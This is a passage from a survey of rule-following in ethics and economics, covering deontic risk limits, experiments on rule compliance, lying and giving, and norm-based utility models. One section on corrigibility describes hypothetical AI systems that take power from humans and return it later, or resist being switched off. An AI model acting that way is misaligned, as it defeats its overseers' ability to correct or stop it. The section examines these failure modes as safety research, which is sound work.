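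J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 that someone who follows a rule for the sake of its results, even when breaking it would clearly have better results, is guilty of rule worship. Adding an exception for every such case would not help, because the rule would then amount to "do whatever has the best results".

One answer is that people are bad at recognising exceptions. The driver at the empty junction should go if the collision risk is below one in a million. Suppose the risk is one in ten million on nine nights out of ten, but one in a hundred thousand on the tenth, when she is tired. Her average risk is then

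0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.00000109

This is just above the limit, so always waiting is better than going whenever the road looks clear, even though going would be better on most nights. But if she can't tell when she is tired, she should assume the average risk tonight, so an act consequentialist would wait too. If she can tell, she could go on the other nine nights, and Smart's objection applies again. So fallibility supports a rule mainly when people overestimate their own judgement, or when a rule that allowed for it would be too complicated to teach.

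Hooker replies that rule consequentialism can be defended as the theory that best fits and explains people's considered moral convictions, without a commitment to maximising good results. Someone who accepts it for that reason can consistently keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good overall. But this defence makes the theory somewhat less appealing to people who wanted to judge norms by world states, since outcomes now matter only because of how well they organise convictions about rules.

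### Prohibitions and small risks

An absolute prohibition is straightforward when the agent knows what her act will do, but she rarely knows this. Driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, and almost nobody thinks this risk makes the drive wrong. An absolutist could say that an act is permissible only if its probability of violating the prohibition is below some limit, such as 5%. But any figure seems arbitrary, and the limit also gives strange results when an agent performs several acts.

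Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed this with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a sniper shoots him. The sniper accepts that she should kill a deliberate attacker to protect others, but has an absolute prohibition on killing someone who endangers them by accident. She doesn't know whether either skier realises what he is doing. If each has an independent probability p of being innocent, shooting both kills at least one innocent person with probability

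1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

With p = 4%, each shot is within the 5% limit, but the two together carry a risk of 7.84%, so the sniper may shoot either skier but not both. Ten such shots would carry a risk of about 34%, and seventeen just over 50%.

If she applies the limit to each act separately, whether she may shoot both skiers depends on how many bullets she needs, which shouldn't matter. When the skiers line up so that one bullet would kill both, shooting them is a single act with a risk of 7.84%, and the limit forbids it. Applying the limit to her running total is no better. She would then have to let the second avalanche kill ten people only because she had already stopped the first.

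Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed a separate risk limit for each person whose rights are at stake. Each skier faces a 4% risk of wrongful death, so the sniper may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. Critics answered that the original problem returns when one person faces several risks, since two independent 4% risks to the same person combine to 7.84%. Michael Huemer added that the proposal favours spreading risk. It would allow an agent to expose a thousand people to a 4% risk of death each, with 40 deaths expected, but not one person to a 6% risk.

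The absolutist could drop the limit and give the prohibition lexical priority, but she would then have to minimise the probability of a violation, whatever else she had to sacrifice. Chad Lee-Stronach avoids this by letting her ignore very small probabilities. Lazar objects that what such a cut-off lets an agent ignore depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. A firefighter planning a controlled burn might face a 3% chance of a dangerous change in the wind. If she is allowed to ignore any chance below 1%, she can divide the change into four wind directions with a 0.75% chance each and ignore them all.

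Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Any large criminal justice system will convict some innocent people, so a limit on the chance of ever doing so would rule out every such system. Sven Ove Hansson suggests judging the whole system instead. On his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This is close to choosing rules by their outcomes, with the added requirement that each person benefit. But a system can improve a person's prospects and later kill her, and philosophers who base morality on what everyone could accept disagree about whether to judge the system before or after the harm occurs.

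### Weighing duties by their probability

Lazar thinks deontologists can handle risk without probability limits. He borrows from expected utility theory the ideas that an agent can compare the strength of the reasons for and against an act, and that she should weight each reason by its probability. The reasons can be agent-relative, so they can include a duty not to kill that is stronger than the reason to prevent killings by others. The earlier calculation about a patient's consent used this approach in a simple case.

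In the skiers case, suppose saving ten people has weight B, killing an innocent person has weight c against it, and each shot has probability p of killing an innocent person. One shot is then worth B − pc and two are worth 2B − 2pc, whether the sniper uses one bullet or two, so if either shot is justified, both are. The difficulty disappears because expected values add, unlike the probability of at least one violation.

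This works for a constraint that enough lives could outweigh. An absolutist can also use expected utility, as Lazar and Lee-Stronach have proposed, by putting an upper bound on the value of saving lives. In the encyclopedia's illustration, saving lives is never worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of lives then justifies killing an innocent person for certain, but enough lives can justify a risk of up to nearly 10%. However, with an upper bound, additional lives must eventually count for less, which can bring back the problem with the two skiers. Suppose saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 75. At p = 4%, the risk in each shot subtracts 40. One shot is worth 50 − 40 = 10, but two are worth 75 − 80 = −5, so the sniper may shoot either skier but not both.

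Lazar rejects the requirement to maximise. He supports this with three cases involving runaway trolleys:

- A man may turn a trolley away from ten people, although it will kill two on another track.
- If one trolley is heading for ten people and another for his son, and he can stop only one, he may save his son.
- He may not save his son by turning a trolley towards two other people.

If all reasons are weighed on a single scale, saving ten people outweighs not killing two, and a father's saving his son is at least as important as saving ten. It should then be permissible for him to kill two people to save his son. Lazar concludes instead that reasons have two kinds of strength, one for justifying an act and one for requiring it. Saving ten people is a strong reason for justifying an act but a weaker one for requiring it.

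His first decision rule permits an act if every better alternative would require an unreasonably large sacrifice from the agent, or would be better only because of its benefits to her. This explains why someone may give away a theatre ticket but doesn't have to. In the last two trolley cases, however, the man's sacrifice is the same, and the moral gain is at least as large when he could save ten people as when he could avoid killing two. The size of the gain therefore can't explain why only the second sacrifice is compulsory.

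Lazar's more general rule does better. It permits an act if the total reasons for it outweigh the requiring reasons against it, all weighted by probability. Suppose saving ten people has a total weight of 12, of which only 3 is requiring. Suppose also that not killing two people has a requiring weight of 10, and saving his son has a total weight of 5. The rule then permits turning the trolley to save ten (12 against 10) and saving his son instead of ten others (5 against 3). It does not permit killing two people to save his son (5 against 10). These weights reproduce the three judgements but don't explain why the requirement not to kill should be so much stronger than the requirement to save.

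Sergio Tenenbaum and Hansson doubt that deontologists should use expected utility at all. If a man recklessly endangers a woman and by luck does no harm, a deontologist may think he has still wronged her, and so may not treat the act as equivalent to a safe one. Standard expected utility theory doesn't let the value of a result depend on how likely the alternatives were. Lazar would include the recklessness in the utilities. He argues, for example, that a soldier who kills an innocent person acts more wrongly the more likely it was, when she fired, that the victim was innocent. This seems reasonable, but the outcome then has to include the agent's evidence, which makes the theory harder to test against anyone's judgements.

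Lazar also leaves open how to evaluate a sequence of risky choices when earlier or later acts affect whether the present one is permissible. Someone who thinks such interactions are common will not consider the skiers problem fully solved.

### Whether capable agents will care only about future states

Lazar gives AI design as a further reason to work on this, since engineers already build artificial agents on probability and decision theory. People on AI safety forums have argued over whether very capable systems should, or inevitably will, have preferences only about future states. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, distinguishes these preferences from all others. An agent with preferences about future states chooses a course of action by what the world will be like after the action is complete, and usually long after. Other preferences can also depend on what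 happens along the way.

Byrnes thinks preferences purely over future states are a poor fit for corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people shut it down or change its goals. A system with the goal that humans end up in control could take power from them now and return it much later. The goal that humans remain in control would rule this out. He sketches a system that scores each plan on its eventual results and on how well it matches the idea of humans remaining in control, then combines the scores. If it uses a weighted average, as he suggests it might, good enough results could outweigh human control, so human control wouldn't be a side constraint. He considers it an open question how the system would learn the idea and apply it in unfamiliar situations.

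One commenter pointed out that earlier papers on corrigibility had already defined utility over whole histories, so limiting utility to future states can't be what had held researchers back. Another said the proposal was too vague to assess and asked for a mathematical version in a toy environment. Byrnes answered that he didn't yet have a working plan and was rebutting a claim that the approach could never work. A third commenter objected that if a system merely prefers histories in which people press the off switch and it then shuts down, it has a reason to influence whether they press it. People want the switch to work if they choose to use it.

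Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, considers three reasons to expect that such systems will care only about future states. Systems with only these preferences might outcompete the rest, these preferences might crowd out others as a system reflects on its goals, or training might select for them. He replies that a system that also has other preferences could become powerful enough to prevent competition, and that he has seen no convincing version of the argument about reflection. He takes the argument about training more seriously. He expects future AI trained mainly by reinforcement learning to be ruthless by default, but hopes that differently designed rewards could prevent this. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need to build systems whose long-term consequentialist motivations would still lead to good results under extreme optimisation. These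 are predictions and conceptual arguments, and the forum posts offer no experiments that would decide between them.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* argued that act-based preferences may not last. A system that doesn't want to commit murder won't automatically have a reason to build a successor that shares this aversion, whereas a system that wants more people to live will want its successor to share that aim. Another commenter said that act-based preferences with fewer loopholes look more like goals about consequences. Byrnes's preference for humans to remain in control avoids the successor problem, because a successor that seized control would violate it too. But a system that treats loss of human control as equally bad whoever causes it has a reason to take control from a few people whenever this would stop someone else from taking it from many, as in Nozick's case of one violation that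 prevents five.

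## Choice experiments that test whether people care only about outcomes

Researchers cannot use real killings to test Nozick's side constraint, and people have nothing at stake when they answer hypothetical dilemmas. Economists therefore study smaller norms, such as sharing money, telling the truth and waiting when told to, and let participants earn more by breaking them.

Most of these experiments test for outcome-based preferences, which economists define as preferences that depend only on who receives which payoff. Such preferences need not be selfish. Someone who gives away half her money because she dislikes inequality has outcome-based preferences if she would want the same split however it came about. Experimenters usually change what a participant does, or what else she could have done, while keeping everyone's payoffs the same. If her choice changes, something other than payoffs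 matters to her.

### A donation that may never happen

In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) varied the chance that a decision would have any effect. In their laboratory experiment in Zurich, each participant decided how much of 20 Swiss francs to give to Doctors Without Borders, marked the amount on a form and sealed it in an envelope. The spin of a wheel then determined whether the researchers opened the envelope and carried out the decision or shredded it unopened, in which case the charity received an amount fixed in advance. Before deciding, participants knew the probability p that their decision would count.

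Let u(d) be the value a participant places on the consequences of donating d, and c the value she places on the fixed donation. If she cares only about consequences, she maximises

p × u(d) + (1 − p) × c

Her choice of d has no effect on c, so for any p above zero the best donation is the one with the highest u(d). A lower p reduces the expected cost of giving and the expected benefit to the charity in the same proportion.

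The result holds even without expected utility theory, because it requires only that she respect first-order stochastic dominance, which means that she doesn't turn down a lottery that gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome. Suppose that at some p she would rather give 5 francs than 2. She must then like the consequences of giving 5 at least as much, because otherwise giving 2 would replace a worse result with a better one and leave everything else unchanged. It follows that giving 5 is at least as good at every other p too. Many alternatives to expected utility theory also assume that people respect stochastic dominance. Some reasonable preferences violate it, however. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?*, describe someone who must accept one of two unfair outcomes and wants the odds between them to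 be as even as possible.

A pure deontologist doesn't respond to p either. She first finds the donations that best fulfil her duty and considers consequences only to choose among them. The probability of shredding doesn't change her duty, and by the argument above, it doesn't affect her choice among those donations.

Someone with both motives is different. She maximises

p × u(d) + v(d)

where v(d) is the value of making that decision in itself. It isn't multiplied by p because she makes the decision even if the shredder destroys it. Suppose she thinks a donation of 2 francs has the best consequences but feels a duty to give 5, with u(d) = −(d − 2)² and v(d) = −(d − 5)². At the best donation the slope of the total is zero:

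−2p(d − 2) − 2(d − 5) = 0

d = (2p + 5)/(p + 1)

| Chance that the decision counts | Consequences only | Duty only | Both motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 4.73 |
| 1% | 2 | 5 | 4.97 |

As p falls, she gives less weight to the consequences but the same weight to the duty, so her donation moves towards 5. A donation that changes with p is therefore evidence of mixed motives. A constant donation is harder to interpret, since it could come from either pure type or from someone who believes her duty is to give the same amount she would choose for its consequences.

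### How giving changed with the probability

Chen and Schonger told some of their 264 laboratory participants that their decision had a 15/16 chance of counting and told others that it had a 3/16 chance. They also varied the fixed donation, which was either nothing or the full endowment. They know the decisions of only 71 participants because they shredded the other envelopes. Those 71 gave an average of 25% of their money when the decision was likely to count and 38% when it was unlikely to count.

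| Donation if the envelope was shredded | Average given, 15/16 chance of counting | Average given, 3/16 chance of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 40% |
| Everything | 20% | 34% |

The second experiment was online, with 902 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They could give the Red Cross any part of a 50-cent bonus, and their decision counted with a probability of 100%, 67%, 33%, 5% or 1%. Average giving rose from 18% of the bonus at a probability of 100% to 27% at 1%. Chen and Schonger describe the effect as a 33% increase because their fitted line rises by about 7 percentage points as the probability falls from 100% to zero, relative to average giving of 23%.

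Neither result is very strong. The laboratory difference in average giving is significant only at the 10% level, although a comparison of medians is significant at the 5% level. The online estimate is significant at the 5% level, but only at the 10% level with controls for background characteristics. The probability explains less than 1% of the variation in online giving, so differences between people matter far more.

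A rival explanation is that participants cared about fairness in expectation. Suppose someone wants the charity to receive 10 francs on average. If the charity gets nothing when the envelope is shredded, she should give about 10.7 francs when p is 15/16 and all 20 when p is 3/16. If it gets everything when the envelope is shredded, she should give about 9.3 francs when p is 15/16 and nothing when p is 3/16, because the expected donation is already above 10 francs. A lower p should therefore increase giving in the first version and reduce it in the second. In the laboratory, giving rose in both versions as p fell, and the online estimates also showed the same direction of change whatever the fixed donation was.

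Participants might also think less carefully about a decision that will probably never count, and fall back on a simple rule such as giving half. Laboratory participants spent about as long on the decision at either probability, which is evidence against this explanation. The online data include only the length of the whole session, a poor measure of the time spent on one choice. Carelessness could also raise average giving if people picked amounts at random, because they would then give half on average. For this alone to raise the online average from 18% to 27%, about 28% of participants would have to start choosing at random as the probability fell. That seems like a lot, but the timing data don't rule it out.

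If the effect is real, it matters for other experiments too. Researchers often ask participants to make many decisions and then carry out one at random, so each decision has only a small chance of counting. Chen and Schonger argue that this makes people look more generous than they would if every decision counted. They see a possible parallel outside the laboratory in economists' finding that people were less likely to join bone marrow registries if they came from ethnic groups whose members were more likely to be called on to donate. However, nobody assigned those probabilities at random, and people who join a registry are not anonymous and can later withdraw.

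### Waiting at a light that protects nobody

In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) devised a task in which following a rule benefits nobody. A participant walks a stick figure past five traffic lights and loses money as time passes. The stated rule is to wait at each red light until it turns green, but the participant can walk on at any time without penalty. In their experiment, 62.5% of participants followed the rule, and they later cooperated more than the rule-breakers in games about contributing to a common fund.

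Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, simplified the task and ran it and its variants with 14,034 participants, nearly all online. The participant moves a circle to a single red light and then across a finishing line. The light turns green after 12 seconds. She starts with 20 units of money, worth $1 in total, and loses one unit per second. Nobody else gains or loses from what she does, and she is told that she earns most by reaching the line as quickly as possible.

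A participant who cares only about outcomes should ignore the rule to wait, since waiting costs her money and helps nobody. Among 4,970 participants who began the task right after reading the instructions, 70.0% waited. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about how much they would earn if they waited and if they didn't, and 57.8% of them waited. The questions draw attention to the money, so the difference suggests that some people in the first group had missed the incentive or followed the rule without thinking about it. Participants who followed the rule gave up 48% of their possible earnings on average.

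The familiar meaning of a red light doesn't explain much of this compliance. Gächter and colleagues also ran an abstract version in which the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, and 59.7% of 1,251 participants complied. In a university laboratory, 60.2% of 103 students waited at the traffic light. Patience may matter more, since patient participants were more likely to comply. But 56% of participants across five countries followed the rule in another task by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov that involves no waiting. The rule in that task is to put balls in a blue bucket, although a yellow one pays more.

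Confusion may explain some individual choices to follow the rule, but it doesn't fit the pattern across repeated rounds well. If followers had misunderstood the task, we would expect fewer of them to wait after seeing how much waiting cost. A group of 239 participants answered the questions about earnings and then did the task alone three times. Compliance rose from 49.8% in the first round to 63.2% in the second, and was 59.0% in the third.

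### Four possible reasons to comply

Gächter and colleagues' CRISP framework lists four possible reasons for conformity with a rule (C): respect for the rule itself (R), incentives such as fines (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P). Social expectations are beliefs about how many people follow the rule and how many disapprove of breaking it. Social preferences are concerns about what happens to others. In the basic task, incentives work against compliance and the choice doesn't affect anyone else, so only respect for rules and social expectations remain as possible reasons to comply.

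The second set of experiments measured those expectations and showed that they were clear even for a pointless rule. Of 99 people who judged the task without doing it, about 80% thought others would consider it very appropriate to follow the rule, and about 90% thought others would consider it inappropriate to break it. A separate group guessed what share of participants had complied, and their median guess was 60%, close to the true figure.

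Gächter and colleagues tested whether people act on such expectations by asking participants what they would do in five cases, which differed in how many others complied or disapproved of violations. They paid participants according to these answers, so lying would cost them money.

| | Varying how many disapprove of violations | Varying how many comply |
|---|---|---|
| Comply when 0–20% of others do so | 35% | 29% |
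| Comply when 81–100% of others do so | 56% | 56% |
| Comply in all five cases | 19% | 20% |
| Break the rule in all five cases | 29% | 34% |
| Start to comply once enough others do so | 30% | 31% |

The remaining participants switched back and forth. People who start to comply once enough others do so behave much as Elster's norm "If others do Y, then do X" prescribes. Those who comply in every case are the most likely to respect the rule itself. Gächter and colleagues combined these data with a later replication and put the share of people who always comply at 22% or 23%, which they regard as a lower bound on how common respect for rules is.

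That figure may be too high because each answer had only a limited chance of affecting the participant's payment. Chen and Schonger's theory predicts that this makes people with mixed motives act more on duty. There is no obvious sign of a large bias, since 56% complied in the most favourable case, about the same as when people made a single decision that was certain to count. But the figure also includes anyone who complied in every case out of confusion or to please the researchers.

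### Bad examples, harm and punishment

The third set of experiments tested whether people respond to what others do. After one round alone, participants did the task alongside one to six other circles, which replayed the movements of earlier participants. In a comparison group with no other circles, 77.2% complied in the second round. Seeing others comply made little difference. With at least two others present, a single rule-breaker reduced compliance by about eight percentage points, and compliance fell to 55% when all six others broke the rule.

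The effect partly persisted when participants went back to doing the task alone. Seeing violations also changed opinions about them. In a separate test, 42% of people who had watched six others break the rule thought most people would find breaking it at least somewhat appropriate. Bad examples reduced compliance, but it never fell below 40%, even among participants who had answered the questions about earnings.

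The fourth set gave participants more conventional reasons to comply. Gächter and colleagues set aside $1 for the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule. In two other versions, they kept this threat and added a 10% or 90% chance that a violator would lose all her earnings from the task.

| Version | Complied | Would comply whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
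| No harm, no punishment | 55% | 27% |
| Breaking the rule costs the Red Cross $1 | 61% | 39% |
| Same, with a 10% chance of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| Same, with a 90% chance of punishment | 78% | 57% |

The last column comes from separate participants who answered the questions about different levels of compliance and disapproval.

The threat to the charity raised compliance by only seven percentage points. In that version, 39% of participants broke the rule, costing the Red Cross $1 to save themselves less than $1. Adding weak punishment made almost no further difference, as a calculation of payoffs predicts. If breaking the rule earns 16 units and waiting earns 8, breaking it is still worth 14.4 units on average with a 10% chance of losing everything, but only 1.6 with a 90% chance.

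Even then, 22% broke the rule, although doing so lowered their expected earnings and hurt a charity. Some may have been gambling, and Gächter and colleagues suggest that others were defiant or expected other participants to break it. Whatever their reasons, this result is a reason not to assume that every choice in this task was considered. If some people break the rule when both they and the charity would be better off if they followed it, some probably follow it by mistake when they would earn more by breaking it.

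The baseline result is still hard to explain by outcome-based preferences, because mistakes would have to account for more than half of all choices. But many participants seem to follow the rule partly because they expect others to follow it or to disapprove of breaking it, so the experiments don't show that 55% of people respect rules unconditionally.

### Who made the rule

In all these experiments the rule came from the researchers, whom participants may regard as an authority. Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026), in *The resilience of rule compliance in a polarized society*, studied 8,340 Americans around the 2024 presidential election and told some of them that the rule came from a political ally or opponent instead. Participants watched 20 coins disappear one per second and could stop the loss at any time, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign became a plus. Following the rule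 cost at least 12 coins, worth 10 pence each.

57.8% of participants complied when the experimenter set the rule, 52.6% when a supporter of their own party set it, and 52.3% when a supporter of the opposing party did. The two party figures were nearly equal even though participants reported feeling far closer to their own side. Compliance was lower among people who felt distant from whoever set the rule (50.3%) than among those who felt close (55.7%). However, the researchers didn't assign these feelings at random, so something else about the participants may explain the difference.

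Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI versus humans as authority figures*, used the same task to compare a rule from ChatGPT with one from another member of the public. Compliance rates among the 977 participants were 64.3% for ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% for the other person's. The rates were similar even though participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to other people and tended to deny that its rule felt as if it came from a real person.

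If people followed rules mainly out of loyalty to the person who made them, these changes should have had larger effects. The results fit better with the idea that stating a rule is enough to get many people to follow it. However, the changes didn't entirely remove the experimenter's authority, because the researchers still presented the rule and ran the task in every condition.

### Lying for money

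In the rule-following tasks, complying and breaking the rule lead to different payoffs. Other experiments compare two ways of reaching the same payoffs. In *Deception*, Uri Gneezy (2005) had a sender advise a receiver about two options. Only the sender knew what each option paid, but the receiver made the choice. The sender could truthfully name the option better for the receiver, or lie and name the one better for the sender.

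Gneezy compared these senders with people who chose directly between the same pairs of payoffs, without sending a message. About four in five receivers followed the senders' advice, so he carried out each direct choice with 80% probability to make the two situations comparable.

| Gain to the sender | Loss to the receiver | Lied to get this result | Chose this result openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
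| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In every row, many more people were willing to take the money than to lie for it. A preference over payoffs alone can't explain this gap. Consequences also mattered, since fewer people lied when the lie hurt the receiver more, and more people lied when they had more to gain.

Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik (2009) showed in *Would I Lie to You?* that the data can be explained more simply, without assuming that each sender weighed the wrongness of lying against the money. Dividing the share who lied by the share who wanted the result gives 55%, 40% and 58%. These figures are close enough to fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer what the lie would bring. The first group would then be treating honesty as a side constraint, at least for gains of up to $10, and the second would have outcome-based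 preferences.

Other researchers have studied lies that nobody can detect. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and a higher report usually earns more money. Everyone's payment depends on the number she reports, not the number she rolled. If she cares only about payoffs, she should report the same number whatever she rolls, and if she wants more money, she should report the number that pays most.

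Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Many people who lied did not report the highest-paying number. They may have wanted to look honest, since reporting that number arouses more suspicion. Abeler and colleagues tested a range of explanations in new experiments and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

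### Changing the menu

Sen's dinner guest takes an apple when there are two but leaves the last one. John List (2007) found something similar with money in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum and the other has to accept it. List gave both people $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to keep or share. 71% of dictators gave something. When List also allowed dictators to take $1 from the other person, the share who gave something fell to 35%. When they could take up to $5, it fell to 10%.

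The new options didn't change what any donation would achieve. Giving $1 left the dictator with $9 and the other person with $6 in every version. Suppose a dictator most prefers to give $1, and likes other divisions less the further they are from that one. Adding an option to take money should not change his choice, because taking is even further from his favourite than giving nothing. If all dictators had preferences of this kind, only those who gave nothing should have switched to taking, and the share who gave should have stayed at 71%.

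A likely explanation is that the menu changes what an action means. Giving nothing looks selfish when it is the meanest choice available, but restrained when the dictator could have taken $5. A utility function can account for this if it includes the menu or the norm that applies to it, but then it no longer depends on payoffs alone.

### Approval and self-image as outcomes

Someone who thinks people care only about outcomes could reply that participants may wait, give or tell the truth because they want other people's approval or a good conscience. These are also results of an action, so a person who seeks them is still pursuing outcomes, even if economists left them out of the payoffs.

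Approval by others matters in some cases. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let people leave a $10 dictator game and take $9 instead. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Leaving makes no sense for someone who cares only about payoffs, because she could have stayed and kept all $10, or kept $9 and given $1 away. Yet about a third of participants left. Almost nobody left when the recipient would never hear of the game anyway. Those who left were apparently paying to avoid disappointing the recipient, which is a concern about the recipient's beliefs.

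Chen and Schonger's laboratory design excludes this motive better than the others do. If the shredder destroys the envelope, neither the charity nor the researchers can learn what the participant decided. If the researchers open it, others may learn of the donation and approve of it, but u(d) already includes that approval as a consequence, so it can't make the participant's choice depend on p. Their online experiment is weaker here because the researchers saw every decision. A worker who wanted to impress them could do so more cheaply when her generosity was unlikely to cost her money.

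In the traffic-light task, the researchers can see each choice but don't know who made it, so nobody can blame a participant personally. Many participants still say they would comply only if enough others disapproved of violations, and they seem to respond to disapproval that can't reach them. They may have acquired this motive as a habit in ordinary life, where disapproval has consequences, but their choice in the task isn't a means of avoiding disapproval.

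Self-image is harder to exclude. A participant who decides to give nothing may feel mean even if her envelope is shredded unopened, because she still remembers her decision. That feeling belongs in v(d), so giving will rise as p falls, just as it would if she had a duty to give. Chen and Schonger reply that economic models usually treat self-image as an investment with long-term effects, or as something that depends on comparison with others, and that neither is the same as Kantian duty. This distinction is conceptual, and their data don't separate self-image from duty.

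There is some evidence that concern for self-image or appearances, not a sense of duty, explains part of the behaviour in these games. Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for another person, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants did not know whether taking $6 would hurt the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Over 40% didn't click. Someone who felt bound to be fair would presumably want to know, whereas someone who wants to feel or appear fair has a reason not to.

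No experiment of this kind can hide a person's own choice from her while she makes it, so none can rule out that she chooses for the satisfaction of having acted rightly. If that satisfaction counts as an outcome, every act-based preference becomes outcome-based by definition, as it does when philosophers count the act itself among its consequences. The narrower claim that people care only about who gets what is testable, and these experiments count heavily against it. Counting other people's beliefs as outcomes too would explain why some dictators left the game, but not why giving rises when an envelope is likely to be shredded, if that result holds up in larger samples.

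### Pleasing the experimenter, and small sums

Participants may also do whatever they think the researchers want, which economists call experimenter demand. This is a particular worry when the instructions say "the rule is to wait". Gächter and colleagues answer that a rule is by nature a demand for certain behaviour, so the demand is what they are studying. This is fair as long as the conclusion concerns rules stated by someone in authority. It is less convincing as evidence about customs that nobody announced, or about laws whose makers are not present.

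Demand can take subtler forms. A participant may comply because she assumes that the study depends on people waiting, and she wants the research to succeed. She would then be acting on a concern for consequences that the payoffs don't include. List's dictators may have thought that the game was about giving when they could only give, and about taking when they could take. Shredding makes a decision useless as data, but participants can still try to behave as they think the researchers expect. A traffic-light task in which the researchers never learned individual choices would be informative, though they would need a way to measure compliance in groups.

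Most of the sums are small. Waiting 12 seconds in the traffic-light task costs 60 cents, and a participant in the online donation experiment could lose at most 50 cents. Larger stakes don't always change behaviour much. In the die-rolling studies, the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to about $50, and Abeler and colleagues found that the amount made little difference to how people reported. But in Gneezy's game, lying rose from 17% to 52% when the sender's gain rose from $1 to $10 and the receiver's loss stayed the same.

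The stakes are also too small to show whether a participant who waits is following a side constraint or assigns only a small finite penalty to breaking the rule. With a penalty of 61 cents, she would wait for 12 seconds but go if the light stayed red for 13. To distinguish the two, researchers need to vary the cost of compliance and see whether each person eventually breaks the rule, and at what cost.

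## Utility models fitted to norm-following choices

If researchers know how much a person will pay to follow a norm, they can use that amount in a utility function to try to predict her other choices. Economists have proposed many such functions, which differ mainly in what they assign utility to. One simple choice is enough to compare them. A person has $10 and must either keep it all or split it equally with a stranger.

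### Payoffs alone

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed a purely outcome-based function, in which people care about their own money and dislike inequality. For two people, it is

u = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the person's own payoff and y is the other person's. The weight α measures how much she minds having less than the other person, and β how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α.

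Keeping everything gives her a utility of 10 − 10β and splitting gives her 5, so she splits if β > 0.5. If she could give any whole number of dollars, each dollar up to the fifth would cost her $1 and narrow the gap by $2, so she would give all five if β were above 0.5 and none if it were below. The model therefore predicts that people give either half or nothing. Capraro, Halpern and Perc, in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, report that donations tend to peak at these two amounts, although some people give amounts in between.

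Other outcome-based functions give weight to the total payoff or to the worst-off person. In dictator games that Charness and Rabin reported in 2002, inequity aversion was consistent with 75% of the data, while positive weights on both people's payoffs were consistent with 97%. But the second model allows a wide range of weights and so rules out few choices, which makes a high figure easier to reach.

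### A separate term for appropriateness

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, use a norm-dependent utility function, which has a separate term for how appropriate an action is:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

π(a) is the money she gets from action a, and V is the value she places on it. N(a) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how appropriate people collectively consider the action. γ measures how much she cares about this, so it varies from person to person, while N is the same for everyone in a population. Krupka and Weber follow Elster in attaching norms to actions, which means that two actions with identical payoffs can have different values of N.

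Suppose V is the number of dollars, and N is −1 for keeping and 1 for splitting. Keeping then has utility 10 − γ and splitting has utility 5 + γ, so she splits if γ > 2.5. Someone with β = 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's model would split, and so would someone with γ = 3 in this one, so we can't tell from their choices which model fits which person.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's 2016 function instead subtracts a penalty for falling short of the norm:

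u(x) = π(x) − φg(x̂ − x)

Here x is the amount she gives, x̂ is the amount the norm requires, and g is zero if she gives at least x̂ and rises with the shortfall if she gives less. If the norm is to give $5 and g is the shortfall in dollars, keeping everything has utility 10 − 5φ and splitting has utility 5, so she splits if φ > 1. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov estimated φ from how long each participant waited in their traffic-light task.

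In 2020 they proposed a function that adds φη(a) to the value of the money, where η(a) measures how far society approves of the action. They calculate η from the payoffs. An action is more appropriate the less total regret it causes, and a person's regret is the gap between what she could have got and what she did get. If the dictator can only keep everything or split it equally, the stranger misses out on $5 when she keeps it, and she misses out on $5 when she splits it. Total regret in dollars is the same, so the two actions are equally appropriate. Splitting is more appropriate if an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. For example, if the value of money is the square root of the dollar amount, keeping everything causes a regret of 2.24 and splitting causes only 0.93.

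### Acting as if everyone did the same

Alger and Weibull (2013) took their idea from Kant's principle that people should act as they could want everyone to act. For a symmetric game between two people, they propose

u(a, b) = (1 − k)π(a, b) + kπ(a, a)

where a is her own action, b is the other player's, and k is her degree of morality, from 0 to 1. The last term is the payoff she would get if the other player did the same as she does. The function still ranges only over payoffs, but some of them belong to a situation that may never occur.

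In Ada and Ben's untaxed prisoner's dilemma, if Ben cooperates, Ada's utility is 6 for cooperating and 9(1 − k) + 3k = 9 − 6k for defecting. If Ben defects, her utility is 6k for cooperating and 3 for defecting. She should cooperate in both cases if k > 0.5.

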